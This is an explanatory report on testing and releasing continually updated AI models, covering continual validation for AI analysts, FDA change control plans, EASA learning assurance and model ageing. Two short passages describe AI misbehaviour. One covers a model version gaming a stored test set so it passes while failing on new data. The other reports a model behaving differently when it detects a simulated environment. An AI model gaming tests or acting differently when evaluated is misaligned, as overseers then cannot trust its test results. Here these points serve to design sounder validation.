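Frequent releases leave little time for tests. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. With a release every five hours, the developer would have to complete 100 trials a minute, day and night. If each trial is a ten-minute coding task, 1,000 must run at once. Computers can manage that, but if a person needs one minute to judge each result, 100 people must be working at all times.

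A smaller test lets more faults through, and frequent releases multiply the opportunities. Suppose each update has an independent 1% chance of carrying a regression that the tests miss. At one update every five hours, a month has about 150 updates, and the chance of at least one such regression is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

If users notice every regression and the developer repairs it within a day, or about five updates, the system is faulty only about 5% of the time, not 78%. If nobody notices the regressions, they accumulate.

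The calculation also assumes that updates fail independently, which is optimistic or pessimistic depending on why they fail. Unrelated bugs may well be independent, but a flawed reward pushes every update in the same direction, so harm can build up from steps that are each too small to fail a test. If each checkpoint made 0.5% fewer edits than the one before, no comparison between consecutive checkpoints would look alarming, but after 100 checkpoints, or about three weeks, edits would have fallen by 39%.

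### Limiting what can change

A developer can keep training continuously but release less often. A weekly release would combine about 34 of the five-hour updates, and running 30,000 trials between releases would require three a minute instead of 100. Batching helps because it allows longer tests, though the changes are no safer, since the weekly version contains all of them. If a longer test catches nine out of ten regressions that the quick one misses, the chance that at least one goes undetected in 150 updates falls from 78% to 14%.

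This has a drawback for a system like Composer, whose training works best on data from the current weights. Jackson and colleagues expect training on older data to be more difficult and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. One compromise would be to give the frequent checkpoints only to volunteers and the weekly version to everyone else. The volunteers would still be exposed to untested changes, and the model might adapt to their habits, so the weekly tests would need to cover other users as well.

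Another control is to freeze most of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a large grid of weights untouched and adds the product of two thinner grids. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million weights, the thin grids might have 4,096 × 8 weights each, or 65,536 together, about 0.4% as many. Removing the thin grids restores the original model exactly. Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, comes closer to true online learning. It updates a small memory module whenever something surprising happens and keeps the main model frozen.

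Changing only a few weights can still change behaviour substantially, depending on which weights they are. *A Deafening Silence* reports that forgetting increased 23-fold when the output layer was trained along with a LoRA adapter, and that adjusting the training method prevented this increase.

*DYNA* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores new information in an external database of facts, so the model cannot forget what it learned in training. Its answers can still change, because a false entry can cause the same wrong reply as a bad update to the weights. However, a false entry is much easier to find and delete than the effect of a bad update on billions of weights. The database is part of the system's version, so test results apply only to the contents it had at the time.

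A developer can detect gradual deterioration, like the 0.5% fewer edits per checkpoint, more easily by comparing each update with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor. The reference can also serve as a fallback. The clinic's fallback could be the last version that passed every test, or a rule that sends all messages to a nurse, which is slow but doesn't depend on anything the system has learned.

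A monitoring program can switch to the fallback automatically when some measure, such as the share of messages the model marks as urgent, leaves an agreed range. This limits how long a fault lasts when nobody is watching. The program cannot catch faults that the measures don't reflect, and it will sometimes switch when nothing is wrong. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each update, the clinic would see one or two needless rollbacks a month. The rollback also has to include the learning process, because if training resumes from the restored weights with the same reward and data, the system will probably learn the same fault again.

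### One error budget for all updates

In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (October 2026), Sun, Zeng and Wang combine several of these controls in a method they call continual validation, and prove a guarantee that holds no matter how many updates follow. The method applies to AI analysts, which use a language model to analyse data and reach a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a new drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as an existing one.

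A wrong yes is a Type I error, and statisticians commonly limit its rate to 5%. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a target of 10%, in which replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised an analyst's error rate from 8.2% to 78%.

Continual validation works as follows.

1. A person, or the analyst itself, proposes an update. The validator, a separate program, freezes the new version.
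2. The validator simulates new datasets in which the right answer is no. It does this for many scenarios, which differ, for example, in the number of volunteers and how many of them drop out.
3. It runs the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same datasets, and counts the wrong decisions that the new version adds or removes.
4. From these counts, it calculates an upper limit on the new version's error rate in each scenario.
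5. It releases the new version only if every limit is at most 4.52%. Otherwise the current version stays in use. Either way, whoever proposed the update learns the result.

The system starts with the reference analysis if that is known to be accurate enough, and otherwise with a version that passes every decision to a person.

Each test needs new datasets because a version could adapt to a stored set. In the extreme case, it could copy the reference analysis on every stored dataset and answer yes to everything else. It would then pass the test despite an error rate of 100% on new data.

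The validator also has to become stricter over time. If every test has the same small chance of passing a bad version, one will eventually get through. Sun and colleagues therefore set a total risk of 0.5% for the system's whole lifetime, reserve 0.1% of it for mistakes about the reference, and divide the rest among the updates. Update number r gets

0.004 × 6 ÷ (π² × r²)

The first update gets a risk of 0.24%, the tenth gets 0.0024%, and the 150th about 1 in 9 million. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never exceed 0.4% in total. The limit of 4.52% leaves room for the chance that a bad version does get through:

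0.0452 + (1 − 0.0452) × 0.005 ≈ 0.05

So the chance of a wrong yes is at most 5% for each decision, not just on average over the years.

As the test grows stricter, the number of datasets it needs rises only with the logarithm of the update number. If the reference has an error rate of 4% and an update adds no wrong decisions, Sun and colleagues' formula guarantees that the update will pass with about 1,400 datasets per scenario if it is the first, or 3,300 if it is the 150th. Rare failures would require many more trials under the same budget. The 30,000 clean trials for a bound of 1 in 10,000 would become about 60,000 for the first update and 160,000 for the 150th, or more than 500 a minute in a five-hour cycle.

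Sun and colleagues tested the method on two analysts. One judged whether drug products were equivalent, and the other used 14 days of A/B data to decide whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. In each of ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update meant to make the analyst better at finding real effects. The researchers ran every method 20 times and counted the runs that released at least one version with an error rate above 5%.

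| Method | When it releases an update | Drug studies: runs above 5% | App features: runs above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | Always | 100% | 60% |
| Improvement test | If it finds more real effects than the current version | 100% | 95% |
| Static benchmark | If it passes on one stored set of simulated studies | 20% | 0% |
| Learn then Test | If it is on a list of settings tested in advance | 0% | 0% |
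| Continual validation | If it passes on newly simulated studies | 0% | 0% |

Checking only for improvement was about as bad as not checking at all, and in the app experiment it was worse, with one error rate reaching 81.7%. An analyst that reports an effect more often finds more real effects but also makes more wrong decisions, so selecting for finding real effects tends to increase wrong decisions. Continual validation rejected one proposed update that checked the app's data every day instead of once at the end, which raised the error rate to about 17%. Claude then proposed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and used an adjusted threshold on the last day.

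Most of the improvement could be kept without giving up safety. Sun and colleagues measured each method's power, the chance of finding a real effect, and compared it with that of an ideal method that was given nearly exact values for each version's error rate and power. Continual validation reached 82% of the ideal power in the drug studies and 96% in the app experiment. Learn then Test reached only 52% and 80%, because it can release only rules that someone thought of in advance. The static benchmark reached 98% in the app experiment, slightly more than continual validation, but only because its stored studies happened to cover every dangerous update there, which they did not do in the drug studies.

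Twenty runs without a bad release would be weak evidence by themselves, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The guarantee comes from the proof, so it depends on the proof's assumptions, including that the simulated scenarios match the real studies. When Sun and colleagues tried the released drug analysts in 690 scenarios outside the validation set, at least 666 had an error rate of 5% or less. The rest reached at most 5.8%, all in scenarios where volunteers dropped out for reasons connected with their results. Adding randomly chosen scenarios to each round makes such gaps smaller.

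The analyst must also be unable to tell a simulated study from a real one, and a capable language model may not meet this condition. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell whether it is in a simulated environment, and that it behaves differently there.

Finally, each version, including its memory, must stay frozen while it is in use and must decide each study in a single run. If it could repeat an analysis with a 5% error rate ten times and accept any positive result, its error rate could reach 40%. Continual validation therefore replaces weight changes after every case with a series of frozen releases, rather than making such changes safe. The experiments did not involve weights learned in use either, since the updates changed settings and decision rules, and fixed code did the calculations.

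One part of the method could suit a system whose language model changes often. If the model can only choose from a fixed list of analyses, the validator can test a rule that returns yes whenever any of them would. The model cannot make more wrong decisions than that rule, whatever it chooses, so the developer can replace or retrain it without a new test as long as the list stays the same. Testing each analysis separately would not be enough. In one example, two tests each had an error rate near 5%, but the combined rate was 5.87% when the analyst tried the second after the first did not return yes.

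Applying the whole method to Composer would be much harder. The validator can simulate a drug study because it sets beforehand whether the products are equivalent, but coding requests seldom have one right answer. A realistic test would also have to simulate the programmer who reads the code and asks for changes. Jackson and colleagues describe this as the hardest part to model and their main reason for training on real users.

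## Freezing a model and approving its changes in medicine and aviation

Continual validation works only if each version of a model stays frozen while people rely on it. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have traditionally depended on the same condition. If a model is frozen, the version used for the next patient is the one that passed the tests.

Freezing a model also lets evidence about it build up. If a frozen classifier handles 10,000 independent cases in testing and another 20,000 in hospitals without a failure, all 30,000 test the same weights. Together they bound its failure rate at about 1 in 10,000, as long as somebody checked the hospital cases. Retraining after the first 10,000 would have restarted the count.

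### What freezing fixes and what it leaves free

A system with frozen weights can still give different answers, because its answers also depend on the software and hardware that run the model. An operator can choose how much of the system to freeze.

| What the operator keeps fixed | What can still change the answer to the same input |
|---|---|
| Weights | New software or chips, other users' requests, a new prompt or filter |
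| Weights, software, settings and hardware | Random sampling, other users' requests, stored memory and searched documents |
| The whole recorded version, with fixed seeds and a fixed order of addition | Only a fault |

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A language model with frozen weights can fail to meet this definition, because on a busy server it can give different results for the same input.

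The world around a frozen model keeps changing. Hospitals buy new scanners, doctors learn to trust a program more or less than they should, and new treatments change which patients arrive. Even if the model's error rates stay the same, the meaning of its answers can change.

Suppose a program checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. It flags 90% of misplaced tubes and wrongly flags 5% of correctly placed ones. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 tubes are misplaced, it flags 90 of those and 45 correctly placed ones, so two-thirds of its alarms are right. Then better training for nurses reduces misplaced tubes to 10 in 1,000. The program now flags 9 of those and about 50 correctly placed ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right.

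### The American route from locked algorithms to approved plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. High-risk devices usually go through premarket approval. For many others, the manufacturer files a 510(k) submission to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

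These rules suit products that rarely change, but they are awkward for a classifier that its manufacturer could improve every few months, because each significant retraining could require another submission. FDA proposed an alternative in an April 2019 discussion paper, according to the agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The manufacturer would describe its later changes in advance, and FDA would review them together with the original device.

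In February 2020, before any law provided for such plans, FDA authorised Caption Guidance, a program that helps staff take usable ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for later changes. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the federal law on medical devices. Under it, a change needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan that FDA has already approved or cleared. The section applies to all types of medical device, with or without AI.

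FDA published draft guidance for AI in April 2023 and the final text in December 2024. A reissued version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three-part plan. The law firm Knobbe Martens dates the reissue to 18 August 2025. Section 515C binds manufacturers, but the guidance does not. A plan is optional, and manufacturers can instead seek authorisation for each change.

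The 2024 guidance does not include the number of devices that have a plan, and all its examples are hypothetical. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a public webinar, one participant mentions having already taken a plan through review. Outsiders could count the devices with plans from their public summaries, because FDA recommends that each summary describe the device's plan.

### The three parts of a plan

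The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These can include retraining on more data of the same type to improve performance, adding new sources of input such as other makes of scanner, and some changes in use, such as retraining for a subgroup of the patients the authorisation already covers.

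The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components.

| Component | What the manufacturer has to settle in advance |
|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data will come from, who will label them, and how the test data will stay hidden from the people who train the model |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining |
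| Performance evaluation | The measures, the statistical tests and the results that the new version must reach |
| Update procedures | How the new version will reach users, what they will learn about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor it |

Test data should generally come from several hospitals that did not supply the training data. Otherwise, a model can score well by learning patterns specific to one hospital, such as how its staff position patients for an X-ray.

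The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the latest version and the original device. As with Composer's checkpoints, comparing against a fixed original can reveal a gradual decline that is too small to notice in any single update.

Under the final guidance, manufacturers should include their plans for surveillance after release, whereas the draft called for real-world monitoring. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, interprets this as a move towards a more formal approach. ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, already requires this type of surveillance. Manufacturers must gather information from various sources, look for trends and use the results in later designs.

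The last part of the plan, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Each change in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had looked beneficial separately, which illustrates why the combined effect needs its own assessment.

### Automatic and local changes

The guidance also covers devices whose software changes the model automatically, which FDA calls continuous learning. FDA says it will consider plans for such changes, taking into account the device's benefits and risks and the agency's experience with earlier plans, but it has not promised to authorise them. It suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update can do and discuss the plan with the agency before submitting it.

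Automatic changes must still follow the modification protocol, including its tests. The software that retrains the model must therefore test each new version and reject any that fails, much as the validator does in continual validation. A device that changed its weights after every patient, without testing the new version, would be very hard to fit into such a plan.

A plan can also let the model adapt separately at each hospital, if it explains which local conditions justify a local change. The practical obstacle is the amount of test data. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs about

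1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

A hospital that sees five X-rays with misplaced tubes a month would take more than two years to collect enough of them to test a local update properly, so it could not run such a test every month.

### A new X-ray machine, from trigger to release

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that looks for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer has validated the program for certain X-ray machines. Its plan for changes allows retraining the program to improve sensitivity and extending it to other machines. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the manufacturer could add a machine.

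1. **Trigger.** The plan tells the manufacturer to start once it has 20,000 labelled X-rays from a new machine that meets the plan's specifications. About 2,000 of them show misplaced tubes, and the current version finds only 82% of these.
2. **Data.** Three radiologists label every image, as the protocol requires. The manufacturer divides the images by hospital, so that no patient appears in both the training and the test data. It sets aside 600 misplaced tubes from the new machine and 600 from the old ones for testing.
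3. **Retraining.** Engineers train new weights on the remaining images and keep the design of the network, because the plan allows only the weights to change.
4. **Test.** The plan requires the sensitivity on the new machine to be within 5 percentage points of the sensitivity on the old ones, with 95% confidence. The retrained model finds 546 of the 600 tubes on the new machine (91%) and 552 of the 600 on the old ones (92%).
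5. **Release.** The manufacturer adds the machine to the label, tells users what has changed, records the change in its quality system and monitors the results. It needs no new submission to FDA.

The measured difference in the fourth step is −1 percentage point, with an uncertainty of

1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 600 + 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. The true difference therefore probably lies between −4.2 and +2.2 points, and the model passes. It also has to meet the plan's limits on false alarms and match the original device on the old machines.

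A model can fail simply because the test is too small. With 200 misplaced tubes from each type of machine and the same percentages, the range would be −6.5 to +4.5 points. The manufacturer could not release the model, because the test would not have ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

Suppose the retrained model finds only 516 of the 600 tubes on the new machine, or 86%. The manufacturer has to record the failure and look for its cause. If the model is worse on this machine, the change cannot go ahead. If the investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a hospital that exported its images at half the proper resolution, the manufacturer may test again. Baumhardt points out that under the final guidance, only an "unresolvable failure" should block a change.

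Repeated testing raises the chance that an unacceptable model will pass by luck. A model that is exactly 5 points worse on the new machine has about a 2.5% chance of passing a single test. If the manufacturer tried ten such models, each on fresh test data, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. FDA asks how manufacturers will avoid learning too much about a test set they reuse, but it does not prescribe a total risk budget like the one in continual validation. A manufacturer could write one into its protocol.

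### What falls outside a plan

A change can test well and still fall outside a plan. In FDA's example, the manufacturer of the feeding-tube program uses the same images to train a model that detects collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not mention it.

The same rule applies to unexpected improvements. In another hypothetical example, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to detect dangerous instability more reliably and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer cannot claim this new ability under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

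A change listed in the plan can still fall outside it if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. FDA describes a program that recommends ventilator settings. Its manufacturer had to use a different reference standard (the method that determines the right answers) from the one in its plan, so the change required a new submission. Using two radiologists instead of three in the X-ray example would be a similar departure.

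A plan must keep the device within its intended use. It should generally also keep to the device's indications, the patients and conditions the device is for, because FDA finds it difficult to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for other patients or conditions. Narrow exceptions are possible, such as use with an additional compatible device.

A manufacturer that releases a significant change outside its plan without authorisation risks legal action, including seizure of the device or an injunction. Small changes that do not need a submission do not belong in a plan, and the manufacturer only has to document them.

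### Versions and labels

Both the plan and the device need version numbers. FDA's authorisation letter includes the plan's title and version, and only one version can be in force for a device. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, describes the section on versions as one of the main additions to the final guidance.

The numbering of a plan's versions can confuse users even before the first update. At the webinar, a participant pointed out that after several rounds of edits with FDA's reviewers, a device might enter the market with version 9 of its plan, and users would wonder what had happened to the first eight. FDA's staff answered that companies could use any numbering system, as long as both sides knew which text FDA had authorised.

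If the manufacturer later makes a submission for some other change, it has to summarise everything it has changed under the plan. FDA does not intend to reassess whether those changes were adequate, but it needs to know how the device performs now.

Another company that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version from before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise, changes that FDA had never examined in their final form could become the standard for competing products.

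The label should tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After each update, the manufacturer should revise the label to describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The label should not describe changes that are not yet in the available version, because that would mislead users.

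According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the reissued guidance, a new version also needs a new unique device identifier, a code that distinguishes one version or model of a device from another. Hospitals can use it to find out which version produced a particular result. The firm also lists rollback plans among the expected update procedures.

### Learning assurance in European aviation

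Aviation authorities traditionally expect engineers to test every requirement for critical software and trace it to the code that meets it. This does not work for a neural network, because its weights come from data and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model. These should give enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected any errors in the learning process.

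Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning applies this approach to systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). Its examples include visual guidance for landing, automatic taxiing and damage detection in aircraft parts. EASA plans to cover more advanced automation (Level 3) later.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second V for the learning process, which turns the drawing into a W.

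1. Engineers define what the model must do and the conditions in which it must work, such as the weather, the time of day and the types of runway.
2. They collect, label and check the data, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. They train the model and test it on data that it has not met before.
4. They convert the trained model into the form that will run on the aircraft.
5. They test the converted model on the aircraft's hardware and build it into the rest of the system.
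6. They check the data and the learning process again, independently of the first check, and confirm that the system meets the original requirements.

A research project called MLEAP turned this outline into a practical procedure. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice about the project's final report, the project concentrated on whether the data represent real conditions, what can be guaranteed about performance on new data, and how well a model withstands disturbances. The final report will support EASA's work on formal rules.

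The fourth and fifth steps exist because the model that runs on the aircraft, which EASA calls the inference model, differs slightly from the trained model. Converting the trained model may involve storing its weights in fewer bits or combining several operations into one, and the aircraft's processor may add numbers in a different order. Test results for the trained model therefore do not automatically apply to the inference model. Equal accuracy before and after the conversion would not prove that they do, but engineers can run both models on the same images and examine every difference in their outputs.

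A frozen model can be fully repeatable on fixed hardware and software, but its response to an untested image is still hard to predict. Aviation engineers sometimes describe AI as unpredictable by nature. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a working group on AI standards for aviation, refers to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is a fair description of most training but not of every frozen model.

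Issue 2 covers only offline learning, in which the developer finishes training before approval and the model stays frozen afterwards. It does not cover online learning on an aircraft in service. A developer can still collect images from flights, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version. The FDA is more permissive in principle, since it will consider plans for automatic changes.

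### Where the European rules stand in 2026

EASA says the Concept Paper is not yet definitive guidance. Companies can use it to prepare for approval, and EASA can refer to it in individual projects, for example through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an issue applies to one project.

The next step towards formal rules was EASA's notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that the agency published for comment. It does not bind anyone until the agency has considered the comments and adopted a final text. In early October 2026, it was unclear when that would happen.

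The industry standard is also late. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. By 2025, the committee had published only two preparatory documents, a statement of concerns and a list of agreed terms (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

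EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard between 1 August and mid-September 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report, and the working group's page gives a target of 31 December 2026. The committee has already missed one target, so publication by the end of the year is possible but far from certain.

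The delay matters because EASA intends to draw on industry standards when it decides how companies can show that they comply. Until the standard and the rules are final, each company has to agree more of the details with EASA.

### How the two systems handle a change

European aviation has general rules for design changes, and a retrained model would fall under them. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability or airworthiness. All other changes are major. EASA approves most major changes. A design organisation approved by EASA can approve minor changes itself, and some major ones if EASA has given it that right.

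| | US medical device with a plan | European aircraft system |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a retrained model | FDA approves the planned change in advance, and the manufacturer tests and releases the model | EASA, or an approved design organisation within its rights |
| What evidence carries over | The original authorisation, and the methods and pass marks in the plan | Evidence about parts of the design that the change does not affect |
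| What the developer must test again | The new model, against the plan's criteria | The new model and everything that the change affects |
| What triggers a full new approval | A significant change outside the plan, or a departure from its methods, generally needs a new submission | A change so extensive that EASA would have to investigate almost the whole design again |

The two events in the last row differ in scale. A new submission to FDA can refer back to earlier ones for anything that has not changed, so it may involve much less work than the first. A new certificate for an aircraft design is an enormous undertaking, and a retrained runway detector would hardly ever require one. The retraining would more likely count as a major or minor change, depending on what the aircraft or its crew do with the detector's output.

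The main difference is that, in advance, FDA approves a specific change and the test for it, while EASA approves an organisation, which can then handle certain kinds of change even if nobody predicted them. A European company therefore has more freedom with small unexpected changes, but an American manufacturer can release a significant change without waiting for the regulator if it planned for that change.

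FDA's system also depends on trust in the manufacturer, because the agency does not see the test results before the release. FDA must refuse a plan in an application for premarket approval if the manufacturer's production does not conform to the quality rules. For a 510(k), it may refuse the plan if a breach of those rules is likely to pose a serious risk to health.

Under both systems, a developer that changes a model's weights has to measure the model's performance again and cannot rely on test results for the old weights. It can reuse its methods, pass marks and evidence about unchanged parts.

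### Slow corrections and narrow plans

One objection to freezing a model is that known faults stay in use while the developer waits for approval to correct them. Suppose an update to an X-ray machine's software alters its images and lowers the feeding-tube program's sensitivity from 91% to 82%. If hospitals X-ray 100 misplaced tubes a month on the updated machines, the program would leave nine more of them in the ordinary queue each month, or 45 more over a five-month wait for a correction.

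The plan is FDA's answer to this problem, since it lets the manufacturer make any correction it has described in advance without waiting for authorisation. It does much less for faults that nobody foresaw. For these, the manufacturer can warn users, tell them to stop using the program with the affected machine, or go back to an earlier version if it still works. These measures limit the harm, but hospitals lose some or all of the program's benefit until FDA authorises the repair.

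Faster corrections also have risks, because a new version can fix one fault and introduce others, and the tests that would reveal them take time with or without a regulator. The case for speed is therefore strongest when the manufacturer has already tested a correction thoroughly and only the review remains.

Some manufacturers also asked FDA, in comments on its draft guidance, to let plans cover more types of change. FDA says it clarified this in the final text. The agency still recommends a limited number of specific changes, but says more comprehensive testing could support a broader set.

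At the webinar, a participant asked whether clinical studies under a plan would need the formal permission that FDA requires for riskier device trials. Aneesh Deoras of FDA replied that most studies probably would not, and that a change significant enough to need it would probably not be eligible for a plan. This suggests that plans are mainly for improvements that a manufacturer can test on existing or routinely collected data.

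Starting a plan can also be expensive. Baumhardt calls it unfortunate that manufacturers cannot establish one through a Special 510(k), a simplified submission for changes to their own devices. At the webinar, FDA's Jessica Paulsen responded to the same complaint by saying that a new plan may contain too much information for a Special 510(k). However, manufacturers may be able to use one to amend a plan that FDA has already authorised.

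A company whose device is already on the market without a plan will probably need a full new submission to add one. If writing the plan takes as much work as an ordinary submission, the company must do the work of two submissions before its first change, and it saves work only from the third change onwards. A plan may not be worthwhile for a device that its manufacturer expects to retrain once or twice.

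Baumhardt also criticises the guidance for including a lot of general advice on designing AI devices, which manufacturers would expect to find in FDA's separate guidance on that subject. Baumhardt's other criticism is that it leaves some doubt about whether FDA will reject plans from manufacturers whose recent inspections found relevant problems with design controls. FDA excludes these manufacturers from Special 510(k)s.

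The complaint that plans are too narrow is the hardest to resolve, because approval in advance means little unless the plan is specific. If a plan said only that the manufacturer would retrain the model on new data and check that it still worked, FDA could not judge whether the retrained model would be safe. A plan can cover more kinds of change only if the manufacturer can say in advance what would count as a good result for each one.

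Acceptance criteria are easier to set for a classifier than for a program that writes text. A manufacturer can limit how many misplaced tubes a classifier misses. For a program that drafts advice to patients, the manufacturer would first have to decide which of many possible replies are acceptable, and then find a reliable way to check them. The guidance applies to generative AI but contains no specific recommendations for it, according to the FDA's Amir Khan.

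In European aviation, the equivalent complaint is that companies still lack final rules and a finished standard, seven years after the joint committee began its work. In the meantime, EASA lets them work from the Concept Paper, which gives them an early view of what the agency is likely to expect. But EASA warns that the guidelines will change, so a company that follows them now may have to redo some of its work.

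## Deciding when to update a frozen model and how much to test again

A frozen model stays the same while the world changes, so its developer has to judge when it has become too old and which earlier tests still apply to its replacement.

### How frozen models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated thousands of deployments to see whether models get worse with age. They used 32 datasets covering the weather in Basel, delays at four outpatient facilities and 15 airports, and the prices of 11 shares. On each they trained four standard types of model, from linear regression to a neural network. Each simulation picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it and tested the model on data from some time later. Then it calculated

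relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error at training time

Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes and kept only models that predicted well at first. Even so, the models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs.

The models declined in different ways. In some pairs the error grew slowly and sometimes shrank again. In others the model worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. One neural network predicted the weather accurately for a year before its errors rose sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. Some models kept a low typical error, but their worst errors grew. Others got worse and then better again in a yearly cycle, so a test during one of the better months could have missed the problem.

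The 91% includes slight declines as well as severe ones, and all the models predicted a number, such as a delay. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of software that examines tissue samples, warns that the figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds.

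| System | AUC before deployment | AUC after the first six months | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of sudden deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Risk of sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Support for diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the condition. With a calibration slope of 1, predicted risks are as spread out as the real ones. With a slope of 0.71, a patient whose predicted odds are ten times another's has real odds only about five times as high (10^0.71 ≈ 5.1).

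The deterioration and sepsis models lost only 0.01 of AUC in their first six months, but their slopes had already fallen to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have noticed the decline late. Missing inputs, such as laboratory results that had not yet arrived, were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients. This association was found in only four systems and does not prove that missing inputs caused the decline.

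A model's accuracy can fall because the model is out of date or because the cases have become harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) separates these causes by dividing the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on current data. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUC of a model that was never retrained fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. A similar ratio for these figures is 0.799 ÷ 0.838, which means the old model retained about 95% of the retrained model's AUC. Retraining would have prevented most of the decline, but not all.

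Language models also get worse at predicting new text if they aren't updated. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a model trained once on news with one updated every month. On later news, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 30% higher than the updated model's. They also tried to calculate future weights from the weights of past versions, but no method reliably did better than using the latest version. Developers therefore can't count on preparing an update before the new data exist.

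The training method affects how fast a model's performance declines. In one test in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), clinical models lost between 2.64% and 11.5% of their performance over two years, depending on the method. The method with the slowest decline over eight years also had the lowest worst-case AUC, at 0.731, so a slow decline alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

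An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many sessions, can become less accurate because of its own memory. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested agents with frozen weights over 50 to 200 sessions. Accuracy tended to fall as the agents lost details in summaries, confused similar facts or used outdated values. New weights might not fix this, because the information may already be missing from the agent's notes.

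### Whether continual learning is safer

If frozen models go out of date, one answer is never to freeze them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue for this in reinforcement learning. They limit the argument to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward after deployment and face a world too complex for any policy (a rule for choosing actions) they could learn beforehand.

Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why such a system will keep meeting new situations: its own actions change the world, as when a recommendation changes what a user likes; the world changes by itself; people change their goals; and events occur that training never covered. A fixed policy then gets worse until somebody retrains it. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy eventually failed, but one that kept learning continued to work. They conclude that "fixed policies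 are not a viably safer alternative" because they either degrade or need human intervention, and both carry risks.

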